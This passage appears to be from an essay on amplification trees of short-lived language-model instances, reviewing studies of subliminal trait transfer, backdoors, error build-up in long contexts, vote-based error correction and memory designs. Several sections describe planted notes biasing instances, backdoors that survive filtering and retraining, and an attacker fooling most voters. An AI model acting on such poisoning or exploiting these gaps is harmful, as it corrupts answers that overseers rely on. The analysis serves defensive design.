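This matters for fresh instances because the teacher's preference existed only in its context. Ending the teacher would have erased it there, but training on the numbers the teacher had already written put the preference into the student's weights. A tree in iterated amplification meets the condition for this transfer, since the model that learns from the tree starts from the same weights as the instances in it. If a planted note makes instances favour a contractor, their answers to unrelated questions might pass on the preference. In the experiments,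 though, every training example came from the biased teacher, whereas a planted note might affect only a few of the tree's instances.

Restricting replies to numbers, which blocks most attacks between instances, doesn't help here. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that one-digit numbers passed on the trait more strongly than three-digit ones, though they had expected the opposite.

Later studies differ on how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it when training all the weights of a model with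 160 million parameters. So it seems too early to treat training all the weights as a safeguard.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must be the same model. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every control student, and measured how large the rise was compared with a matched control:

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
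|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a common starting point isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The largest rise in the last group was still 61 points, so a different starting point doesn't always prevent the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen. For example, after OLMo learned from a Qwen model with a bias toward cats, it named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before.

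### Cleaning the weights

The most direct remedy is to filter the tree's transcripts before training on them. This can remove answers that mention a contractor for no reason or give an absurd price, but it has trouble with hidden traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used both fixed rules and GPT-4.1 to remove references to the trait, but animal preferences still passed to the student in all eight tasks tested. One of these tasks was summarising, which instances in a tree do constantly. A preference for whales passed almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

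Tang and colleagues give one reason filtering is difficult. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. A filter that inspects transcripts one by one cannot detect the signal in such data, because it lies in the statistics of the whole collection.

Good records may help more than inspection for known problems. If the city notes which pages each answer depended on, it can withdraw every answer that relied on page 40 and train again without those answers. This would not require a filter to recognise a false price, but someone would have to discover the error on page 40 first.

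Another option is to return to a clean *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved before the corruption. This is the closest equivalent to repairing a replica, and the city could do it on a schedule without waiting for a fault. But the restored model has to learn from answers, and if these come from the corrupted tree, the corruption returns. It is also hard to know which checkpoint is clean, because 250 documents in the original training text can plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoors only slowly, and they did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

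Judging by the results of Tang and colleagues, retraining a model with different initial weights would probably weaken hidden traits. It would not protect against openly false answers in the training data, since any model can learn that a tunnel costs 30 million if enough examples give that price. The city would therefore need both different initial weights and a filter for false answers.

The city can also keep older versions of X and ask them the same questions as the new one. If last year's version estimates the tunnel's cost at 300 million and this year's at 30 million, someone should find out why. But a better model should sometimes disagree with its predecessor. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are wrong. It also overrates weaker models that share its errors,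 and an old version of X is likely to share many errors with the new one.

Such comparisons can also miss corruption that appears only under certain conditions. A backdoor stays hidden unless a tester uses the trigger, and a trait can depend on the fixed instructions. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in 13% when given none. To find the trait, the city would have to test X with the exact instructions that the instances in its tree receive.

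## Tests with language models: errors in long contexts and runs built from fresh calls

A restart cannot repair the weights, so it helps a long-running instance only by clearing what has built up in its context. Short lives help much more if the risk of a mistake grows as an instance works than if it stays constant. Several experiments with language models provide evidence on whether the risk grows.

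### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that is hard only because it is long. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or knowledge of the world.

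Almost all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven small and medium-sized models in the main test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total. That score also fell over successive turns, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the decline.

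The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the planted answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of errors with more errors.

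"Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, resisted the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. This may be because their training rewards success at the task more than a plausible continuation. It may also be because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn independently. In that case, part of the resistance would come from something like a small restart at every turn.

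Sinha and colleagues also tested two remedies separately on Gemma3-12B, a model without thinking. These happen to match the two halves of the comparison with replicas. The first was to keep only the most recent turns in the context, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. The second was to sample several answers in each turn and take the majority. This barely helped, probably because every sample came from the same model reading the same history. Dropping the earlier turns lost nothing the model needed in this task, because the latest total contains everything it needs from the past.

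When asked to recheck their earlier work, the Gemma models improved at first, but the checking used up their context sooner. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

It is less clear how much this matters outside such a simple job. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, one mistake similarly led to another. They caution that judging which steps were correct is subjective.

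### A failed attempt in the context

Reasoning models do worse when their context contains a failed attempt at the problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems from mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The models worked either without a draft or with one or two incorrect solutions in the context, which they were supposed to check before writing their own. The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that a group of open models solved some of the time.

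| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The two strongest models lost two or three points, while GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its correct answers. These results may differ from those for the running totals because the model here reads a complete argument about the question it has to answer. That gives it much more to copy than the planted errors in the running totals, which were just numbers from earlier additions.

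Cheng and colleagues measured the copying in the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four given numbers, because solutions to this puzzle have a definite structure. Solutions the model wrote after reading a failed draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions it wrote without the draft. Telling the model explicitly that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts. For a model like this, trying again with a fresh instance is better than asking the old one to improve its work, provided the fresh instance doesn't see the failed attempt.

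*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect in tests of ten frontier and open models. The more wrong answers the context contained, the more likely the models were to repeat them, even when those answers were random. Training on problems with planted errors made models considerably more robust, but the paper doesn't present this as a complete remedy. If developers adopt such training, restarts will have less of this effect to remove.

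### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A long conversation can also go wrong when nobody plants an error. An official might ask a model what the tunnel will cost, then mention in later messages that it is two kilometres long, that the ground is clay and that the price should include ventilation. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared conversations of this kind with single messages containing the same information. They split 600 instructions into pieces and had another model play the user and reveal at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. They tested 15 models and ran each case ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

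Performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. Laban and Hayashi found that the score reached by the top tenth of runs on an instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. Splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

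This happened partly because the models answered too early. They guessed at details that the user hadn't supplied yet, and later relied on those guesses as if the user had supplied them. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which Laban and Hayashi think left room for more assumptions.

A smaller experiment with two models comes closest to measuring the effect of what a restart would remove. At the end of a conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message, and the model tried once more. The model then had the same information as one that received all the pieces at the start, but it also had the old conversation in its context.

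| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces at once, in a fresh conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |

The leftover conversation therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 18. Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put everything they have said into a single message.

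Splitting the material did no harm in one further task, translating a document from German two sentences at a time. Earlier sentences hardly affect how to translate later ones, so a wrong guess doesn't cause later errors. A bottom instance in an amplification tree is even safer, because it gets one complete question and answers it once. A parent that reads its replies one at a time is at more risk, because it can settle on a conclusion too soon. This is another reason to write all the questions first, and perhaps to have a new instance read the replies together.

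### Whether newer models still have the problem

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated that study's test on newer models, and the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost just 10% to 20%.

Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of loss in question answering, whether or not the model could look up documents, and the models that did best on single questions were not always the most robust. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real conversations with patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on follow-up questions. Follow-up questions may be harder, however, so the conversation may not account for the whole fall.

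Such figures can be difficult to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to the conversation itself, because the model that graded the answers did not have access to the evidence from earlier in the conversation and so might not have identified where reused information came from.

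GPT-5 did much better in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests recall of evidence from earlier in a conversation. It answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three states of the conversation that the test compared. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could no longer answer 26 of the questions correctly deep into the conversation, but did so again after the system replaced the history with a compacted version. Compaction is a partial restart, and in this case it let the model use information that it could no longer use with the full history in context.

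The strongest models now seem able to ignore many of the mistakes in their context, but they still perform considerably worse when they have to piece a task together over several turns. An instance therefore ages to some extent, at a rate that depends on the model and the job, so no single rate from these tests would fit every tree.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux utilities from their manuals. A main agent gave small tasks to fresh subagents, partly to keep early mistakes from building up in a subagent's context. When they fed the programs large amounts of random input, the new versions were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones. This doesn't show that the fresh subagents were the reason, since nobody wrote the same utilities with one long-lived agent for comparison,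 and the process also included test suites and separate critics.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, the system that comes closest to combining periodic recovery with replication. MAKER solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in this experiment required 1,048,575 moves.

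Fresh calls to a language model generate each move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The call returns a move and the resulting position. The next call receives both, but not the reasoning behind them.

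Several calls answer each step independently, and the system keeps making calls until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly in both the move and the resulting position.

The chance that the right answer wins is easy to work out if there is only one wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a call gives the right one. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it receives k more votes than the wrong answer. Swapping every vote in that sequence produces one that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, and since this holds for every such pair, the step succeeds with probability

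1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is the formula that Meyerson and colleagues use. It is a pessimistic one when wrong answers differ among themselves, because they then split their votes. For a task of s steps, they raise it to the power s. That gives the following chances of completing a million steps without a single error:

| Required lead k | Calls per step, if each is right 99% of the time | Success with 99% accuracy per call | Success with 99.9% accuracy per call |
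|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1.0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% | almost 100% |

With 99% accuracy, raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more calls and turns a probable failure into an almost certain success. Each step takes roughly k/(2p − 1) calls, where k is the required lead and p is the accuracy. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs a slightly larger k.

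Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated that k = 3 would be enough for GPT-4.1-mini. For k = 3 to be enough, the formula requires each call to be right at least 99.6% of the time. They chose this small model because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models they compared. Pricier reasoning models would have had a higher total cost even if they had never made a mistake. With a lead of three, the run took more than three million calls and produced a complete solution with no errors.

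A replicated service has a fixed number of machines, so it cannot add more when a vote is close. MAKER can make more calls, because a fresh call needs no data beyond the current position. Most steps ended after three votes, and the few that needed more added almost nothing to the total cost.

### Discarding suspicious answers

Before the vote, MAKER also rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, such as a position that does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once. It then makes a new call. An earlier version tried to repair badly formatted answers, but Meyerson and colleagues found that formatting mistakes were often a sign of confused reasoning.

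The answer discarded at step 539,011 illustrates the purpose of the limit. The call wrongly decided that it could move a disk lying underneath the smallest one. It then found three legal moves where the strategy guarantees only one, and kept reanalyzing the same position until it reached an earlier limit of 2,048 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Longer answers were therefore less reliable even within a single call, though their length may have resulted from an earlier mistake rather than caused the errors.

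Rejecting answers because of visible signs of trouble resembles the recovery on suspicion that Sousa and colleagues added to a fixed schedule.

Few answers were long enough to be rejected, so the rule hardly changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced errors that several calls shared. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. With repaired answers and a generous length limit, both were wrong much more often, and discarding the suspicious answers made this less frequent.

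Some steps were still much harder than the rest. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting because many calls read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and so tried to put disk 13 there. The two competing wrong answers proposed this same move and differed only in the position they gave afterwards. If the system had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together and the vote would have been closer.

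A few such steps can decide the outcome of the whole run. With a required lead of three votes, a million-step run succeeds 99.9% of the time if calls are right 99.9% of the time on every step, but only 7% of the time if that accuracy drops to 60% on ten of the steps. If more than half of calls give the same wrong answer on a step, requiring a larger lead makes things worse. When calls are right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three and under 2% with a lead of ten.

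Shared errors like those in the previous section would therefore have ruined the run, but they were rare in this puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 random steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. Copies of a model answering questions of fact share errors much more often, probably because a false belief about tunnel prices comes back on every attempt, while a slip in following clear rules happens on one attempt and not the next.

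### Fresh calls without a vote, and a vote without fresh calls

Castro and Liskov's replicas need both recovery and voting, and MAKER uses both fresh calls and voting. Meyerson and colleagues did not run the full puzzle with either fresh calls or voting removed, so MAKER's success alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Their other measurements allow a rough estimate.

Meyerson and colleagues tested single moves from puzzles of different sizes and found that the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Fresh calls therefore appear to prevent the decline that Sinha and colleagues saw in long runs. At one error in a thousand moves, fresh calls without a vote would complete a nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, about 60% of the time. In earlier work that Meyerson and colleagues cite, models that wrote out the whole solution at once were reliable only up to five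 or six disks, or 31 or 63 moves. The models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fresh calls help even without a vote. They would still be far from enough for 20 disks, where about a thousand moves would go wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues calculated how voting would perform without fresh calls, but did not test it experimentally. If each instance wrote out the entire solution, two instances would almost never produce exactly the same million moves, so no answer could build up a lead. They find that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each call handles. The weak results of majority voting on the running totals also suggest that voting works poorly without fresh calls, although in that test the instances voted after every turn and shared a long history.

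The two parts have different roles, as they do among replicas. Fresh calls keep the error rate from rising and make the answers short enough to compare, and the vote then removes most of the remaining errors. Neither alone would have solved the puzzle, at least with this model.

### A task that came already divided

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no call had to plan or decide how to split the job. The positions of the disks also capture everything that matters about the past, and they fit on one line. The same is true of the running total in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Nobody can write down the state of the argument about the tram so briefly after 500 steps.

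Each move also has only one right answer under the given strategy, so the system can count exact matches. Estimates of the tunnel's cost would need a looser rule for matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

The paper also reports a small test in which the system had to divide the problem itself. The design is close to an amplification tree. Some instances propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, together with a rule for combining the answers, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this until the problems are simple enough or it reaches a depth limit, then solves the pieces and votes again each time it combines them. On multiplication of two five-digit numbers, with enough votes, it got every case right, and on six-digit numbers it got about 95% right. A single instance did worse on both.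 The result is encouraging for amplification trees, since every answer passed up the tree went through a vote. But multiplication has a definite answer and well-known ways of splitting it up, so the test does not show whether a model can divide an open question about a tram line.

The faults in all these experiments were accidental, since nobody tried to make the puzzle fail. Each call read only the fixed instructions, a previous move and a position that earlier calls had produced, so nothing here corresponds to page 40 of the tram report. Meyerson and colleagues argue that giving each instance such a narrow view would make a system easier to audit and leave harmful instances less room to cooperate. Their argument is reasonable and resembles Christiano's case for showing an instance too little to contain an attack, but they did not test it.

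An attacker who could write into the position would need to mislead the model at only one of a million steps. He could choose the step and look for text that fools most copies of the model, so that his answer wins the vote. MAKER never rechecks an accepted step, so every later call would build on the false position.

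## What short-lived workers cannot carry, and designs that keep some memory

Most jobs, unlike a move in the Towers of Hanoi, teach the person doing them something useful. After a week on the tram report, an official remembers that pages 12 and 80 gave different opening dates. She reads the contractor's cost tables quickly, checks one consultant's figures twice because three of them were wrong, and has a rough picture of how the whole case fits together. A fresh instance starts with none of this unless someone has written it down.

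### Knowledge that stays in the worker's head

Workers can hardly write down everything that will matter later, because nobody knows at the time which facts those are. The opening date looks trivial until someone reads, on another page, that there is a penalty for opening late. One critic of dividing up thought in this way compares thinking to a meeting, where someone may stay silent until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success. He thinks a single mind works much the same way, with a huge number of small routines, each triggered by its own cue. In a tree of short-lived instances, each instance ends after it reports, so it can't respond to a cue that comes later.

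Experience with sources is also hard to replace. John Wentworth points out that someone who knows little about a field often can't distinguish real expertise from prestigious fakery. They probably can't tell which advisers could make the distinction either, so asking more people for help doesn't solve the problem. A parent instance that receives two conflicting estimates for the tunnel is in this position. The official would remember which consultant had been wrong before, but the parent has only the two estimates and any reasons given for them.

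Ought adds that a tree can fail even when no instance makes an apparent mistake from its own position, because none of them sees the whole problem. An engineer who joined the discussion of Wentworth's views gave an example from his last job. He regularly sketched algorithms, studied data sheets for lasers and chips, and worked out what users needed. He wasn't the best person for any of these tasks, but he did them because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm. In his experience, ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. He expected that the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it. In the tram tree, the best answer to an expensive tunnel may be to move one stop, but the stops belong to the branch on usefulness, and the instance that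 prices the tunnel gets no information about them.

### Translation and the impoverished overseer

Some skills can't be written down in notes. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Wei Dai. A person who has seen many sentences in two languages learns to translate, but may be able to access that skill only by using it, and so can't state it as rules for others to follow. The skill is therefore lost if no worker is allowed to see a whole sentence, as in meta-execution.

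Christiano accepts this and would split the task anyway. The translations get worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the group may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common questions. He asks whether enough copies of this overseer could still form groups of any level of intelligence, or whether they would get stuck at some level.

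If workers could rely on those simple questions without getting stuck, the questions would form a core for reasoning. Someone could record a person's answers to all of them in a giant table, and a machine could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by looking up answers often enough. Nobody has found such a core. If amplification works well, Christiano thinks it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from humans.

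Even a group of this kind would lack knowledge, and Christiano concedes that it would fail at some problems a single person can solve. He proposes that the group learn to use the information around it, including human experts, and store what it learns, so his defence of workers who know very little relies on a memory. To handle French, for example, the group might work through a grammar and bilingual books and build up its own notes. He admits that using outside facts has risks as well as benefits, but hopes to keep those risks separate from the problem of training the agent.

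The loss is smaller for a language model that already knows French. The skill is in its weights, so every fresh instance has it and can use it on any sentence it is allowed to read in full. Only the narrow view limits its use of French. A restart removes only what the instance learned on the job, such as the contractor's abbreviations, which it may have worked out over 50 pages. The city could therefore give whole sentences to fresh instances and keep most of the translation skill, but this would expose the instances more to whatever the sentences contain.

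### Programmers in a relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a test from September to November 2018 in which people acted as short-lived workers. The tasks came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. Each player had ten minutes, then passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles and solved four.

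The players spent 48 hours on the puzzles, or about 288 turns. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so the same time should have been enough for at least 32. But they did not run a rigorous comparison, and they warn against reading too much into the figures. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles never got more than five players, so work on them stopped after at most 50 minutes. The players also had little practice in dividing up problems. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than normal work on puzzles like these.

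The longest chain had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program set the entry for a number's first digit to "false" instead of "true", and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand a program of that size and find the bug. Fresh workers don't fix this kind of problem because they inherit the code, even though they don't carry over any confusion from earlier turns.

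One participant wrote that his turns varied widely. Sometimes he opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed the full ten minutes to read it. He got furthest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the puzzle. Players also started marking their notes with brackets and strikethroughs to show later players what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

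Another participant gave Wentworth a harsher account, in which the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. This account fits some chains better than others. On one puzzle, the players built quickly on each other's work and got the right answer after three attempts. On another, they made 13 attempts and their final answer was off by only one in the eighth decimal place.

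The experiment is better evidence about chains than about trees, because every player in the relay saw the original puzzle and nobody could send a subquestion to someone else. In 2019, Ought tested trees with different software, in which workers saw only their own subtask. One supporter of amplification had also predicted the relay's poor result, so it gives him little reason to change his mind about larger trees. He expected that explaining a hard puzzle to the next person would make a relay more than 50 times slower than working alone, and later said he would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes.

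Better notes may not always help. The write-up cites research in which people improved a tool one after another and could pass on only limited information. Those who received their predecessor's theory of how the tool worked could do worse, and the researchers suspected that the theory made them stop experimenting too soon. A plausible explanation from an earlier instance might have the same effect on a fresh one.

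### Companies made of narrow roles

Wentworth argues more broadly that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, and that this is visible in ordinary companies. (He described the essay containing this argument as an intentionally one-sided rant.) He expects a business owner who is also a lawyer to write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because neither of the two knows both the law and what the owner wants. At technology companies, he has seen a product designer who could program do far better than a designer and an engineer working together. He sees no general solution to this problem, although there has been money in solving it for centuries.

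He agrees that some work divides well, since production lines and competitive markets depend on it. But good ways to divide work are scarce, and new ones are hard to find. An alignment scheme built on splitting would have to divide every subproblem, and a single one that can't be divided well could make the whole scheme fail.

Supporters of amplification reply that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, so an elaborate procedure gets more expensive as the company grows, whereas developers can work one out once and give it to every copy of a model. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if the hope for amplification depends on it, it should be central to the proposals and people should already be testing it. Supporters also reply that after 100 rounds in which each instance can ask two subquestions, the tree approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could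 use methods that no company could afford. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he would need a reason to expect the opposite at enormous sizes.

Wentworth and a commenter also discussed whether the top instance is a weak point, because everything depends on how it splits the question. The commenter suggested that it pass the question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another. Wentworth objected that the written question is already only a stand-in for what the person wants. For example, the city asks whether to build a tram line, but it may actually want less traffic in the centre. An adviser who spent weeks with the officials would probably find this out, but teams given one sentence might not.

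Part of Wentworth's evidence applies poorly to language models. The owner and the lawyer struggle because each lacks the other's expertise, but a model has learned some law and some programming in the same weights, so every instance has both. Instances still differ in what they have read and in how well they understand what the client meant, and his examples look relevant to those differences.

Wentworth also concedes that 100 people can always match what one person does in a month, because they can let one of them do it alone. He considers this irrelevant, since he is asking whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the work. No single worker can take over the task in a tree whose instances have a fixed lifetime, but several designs that give instances some memory make this possible again.

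### Notes for the next worker

The simplest way to restore memory is to let each worker leave notes. Ought describes a scheme in which a worker H receives the task x, the number of calls left and the previous partial answer. With three calls, the result is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts from an empty answer ("init") and is told that two calls remain. The next worker improves on that answer, and the last returns the result. This is much more powerful than one short session, because the workers can keep thinking, sketching and revising for as many steps as the budget allows. But the notes they pass on must be short enough to read and write within one worker's time.

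A mistake reaches more instances in a chain of notes than in a tree. If 13 workers handle the tram report one after another, a false note from a randomly chosen worker reaches six later workers on average, unless someone corrects it. In the 13-instance tree, a false answer from the bottom reaches only two others. But most workers in the tree also never see most of the notes, so the official's remark about an unreliable consultant would help only two instances there, compared with everyone in the chain.

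### Consulting the same instance twice

In the version of HCH described so far, an instance disappears after it answers. In *strong HCH*, the caller keeps a reference to the instance and can ask it something else later. Callers can also include these references in their messages, so others can consult the same instance.

Restoring an instance for follow-up questions recovers much of what a single short session loses. If the instance that read page 40 reports a price of 30 million, its parent can ask whether the figure includes ventilation, and the instance doesn't have to read the page again. It can also mention details that seemed irrelevant at first, when a later question makes them relevant. This works less well with human workers, because nobody can restore a person's state of mind from an hour ago. Ought would give each follow-up message to whoever is available and rely on the written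 record of the earlier exchange.

The drawback is that an instance misled by page 40 stays available and misled. The parent may also repeat the 30 million back to the instance in a follow-up question, and the instance may take this as a sign that the figure has been accepted and defend it more firmly. *From Spark to Fire*, by Xie, Zhu and colleagues, fits an equation in which ρ(A) rises from 0 to 1 once two agents can message each other. With any of the fitted values for β and δ, a small error between them would therefore grow at first.

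A participant in a forum discussion of strong HCH raised a more basic objection. Suppose that training has already made the model more capable than the human H who manages it. Instead of splitting the question, H can give it to one copy of the model and keep asking that copy for more progress until it has an answer. The tree shrinks to one long-lived worker with a supervisor, and the argument that relied on dividing work into small pieces no longer applies. The participant says that such a scheme might still be sound, and that one could tell H not to do this. But lasting subagents would then offer a range of compromises between capability and security, rather than a plain improvement.

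That seems right for corruption as well. Each follow-up message extends the instance's life, so a tree with unlimited follow-ups has no limit on an instance's lifetime. Capping the number of follow-ups would restore the limit. If the program that runs the tree allows three, an instance handles at most four messages before it ends. The drawback is that the parent would have to choose its questions more carefully, but it could still ask about ventilation.

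### Going back to an earlier version

Christiano's design for meta-execution limits the damage from a lasting instance by never changing it. When a caller sends agent A a question, the caller receives an answer and a reference to a new agent, A′, which remembers the exchange. The original A has no memory of it, and the caller can put its next question to either agent. Ought uses the same arrangement and numbers the versions @1, @2, @3 and so on.

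A caller that suspects a message did harm can therefore return to the version from just before it. This is better than a restart, which would also remove everything useful the agent had learned before that message. The caller can also search for the harmful message. If an agent has received 50 messages and now gives an absurd price for the tunnel, the caller can ask the version saved after message 25 the same question. If that version gives a sensible answer, the harmful message came later. Otherwise, it was among the first 25. About six such tests are enough to find the message, as long as the corruption shows in the answer and persists.

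All this depends on someone noticing a problem, whereas periodic recovery works without any alarm. Going back to a snapshot also leaves the caller's own context unchanged, including the bad reply. And snapshots let a corrupted caller try one argument after another on the same saved version, such as @2.

Snapshots also limit the harm a corrupted instance can do, even without an alarm. Ought prefers unchangeable data because an edit could otherwise affect distant parts of the tree without passing through a parent, making it unclear what each worker should do. Unchangeable data also prevents a corrupted instance from quietly altering something that another branch relies on, so the instance can do harm only through its answer or its questions to its own children.

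Dealings with the outside world don't fit this scheme, since nobody can return a contractor to his state before a phone call. Ought proposes handling them through a reference that workers cannot copy. A worker who passes the reference on loses access to it, and sending a message uses it up and returns a new one with the reply. This prevents two instances from negotiating with the contractor at once, but it doesn't undo anything an instance has already promised.

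### Workspaces that stay open

Workers can also share memory by editing a common page. In one version that Ought describes, the page has labelled slots and each new result overwrites an old one. The page stays short, so a worker can read it in the time available. But later workers see only the latest revision, so if a false figure overwrites a correct one, they can't see the correct figure that would expose the error.

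In Ought's other version, every question keeps its page after the first answer, so a page may start with an empty answer and improve over many visits. The top instance's first division of the question matters less, because it can be revised later. Changes can also travel down the tree as well as up, because rewording a question sends the pages below it back for revision. A worker misled by page 40 who rewrites one question on cost could therefore set off revisions throughout that branch.

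Each worker sees only one page, so someone else has to decide which page gets the next visit. Ought thinks that repeatedly cycling through all the pages may be enough for eventual quality. This would be the closest thing in a tree to the periodic recovery of data, because workers would check every page whether or not anyone had noticed a fault.

How well it works depends on what happens during a visit. Suppose a visit corrupts a sound page with probability c and repairs a corrupt one with probability r. After many visits, the share of corrupt pages settles at

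c / (c + r)

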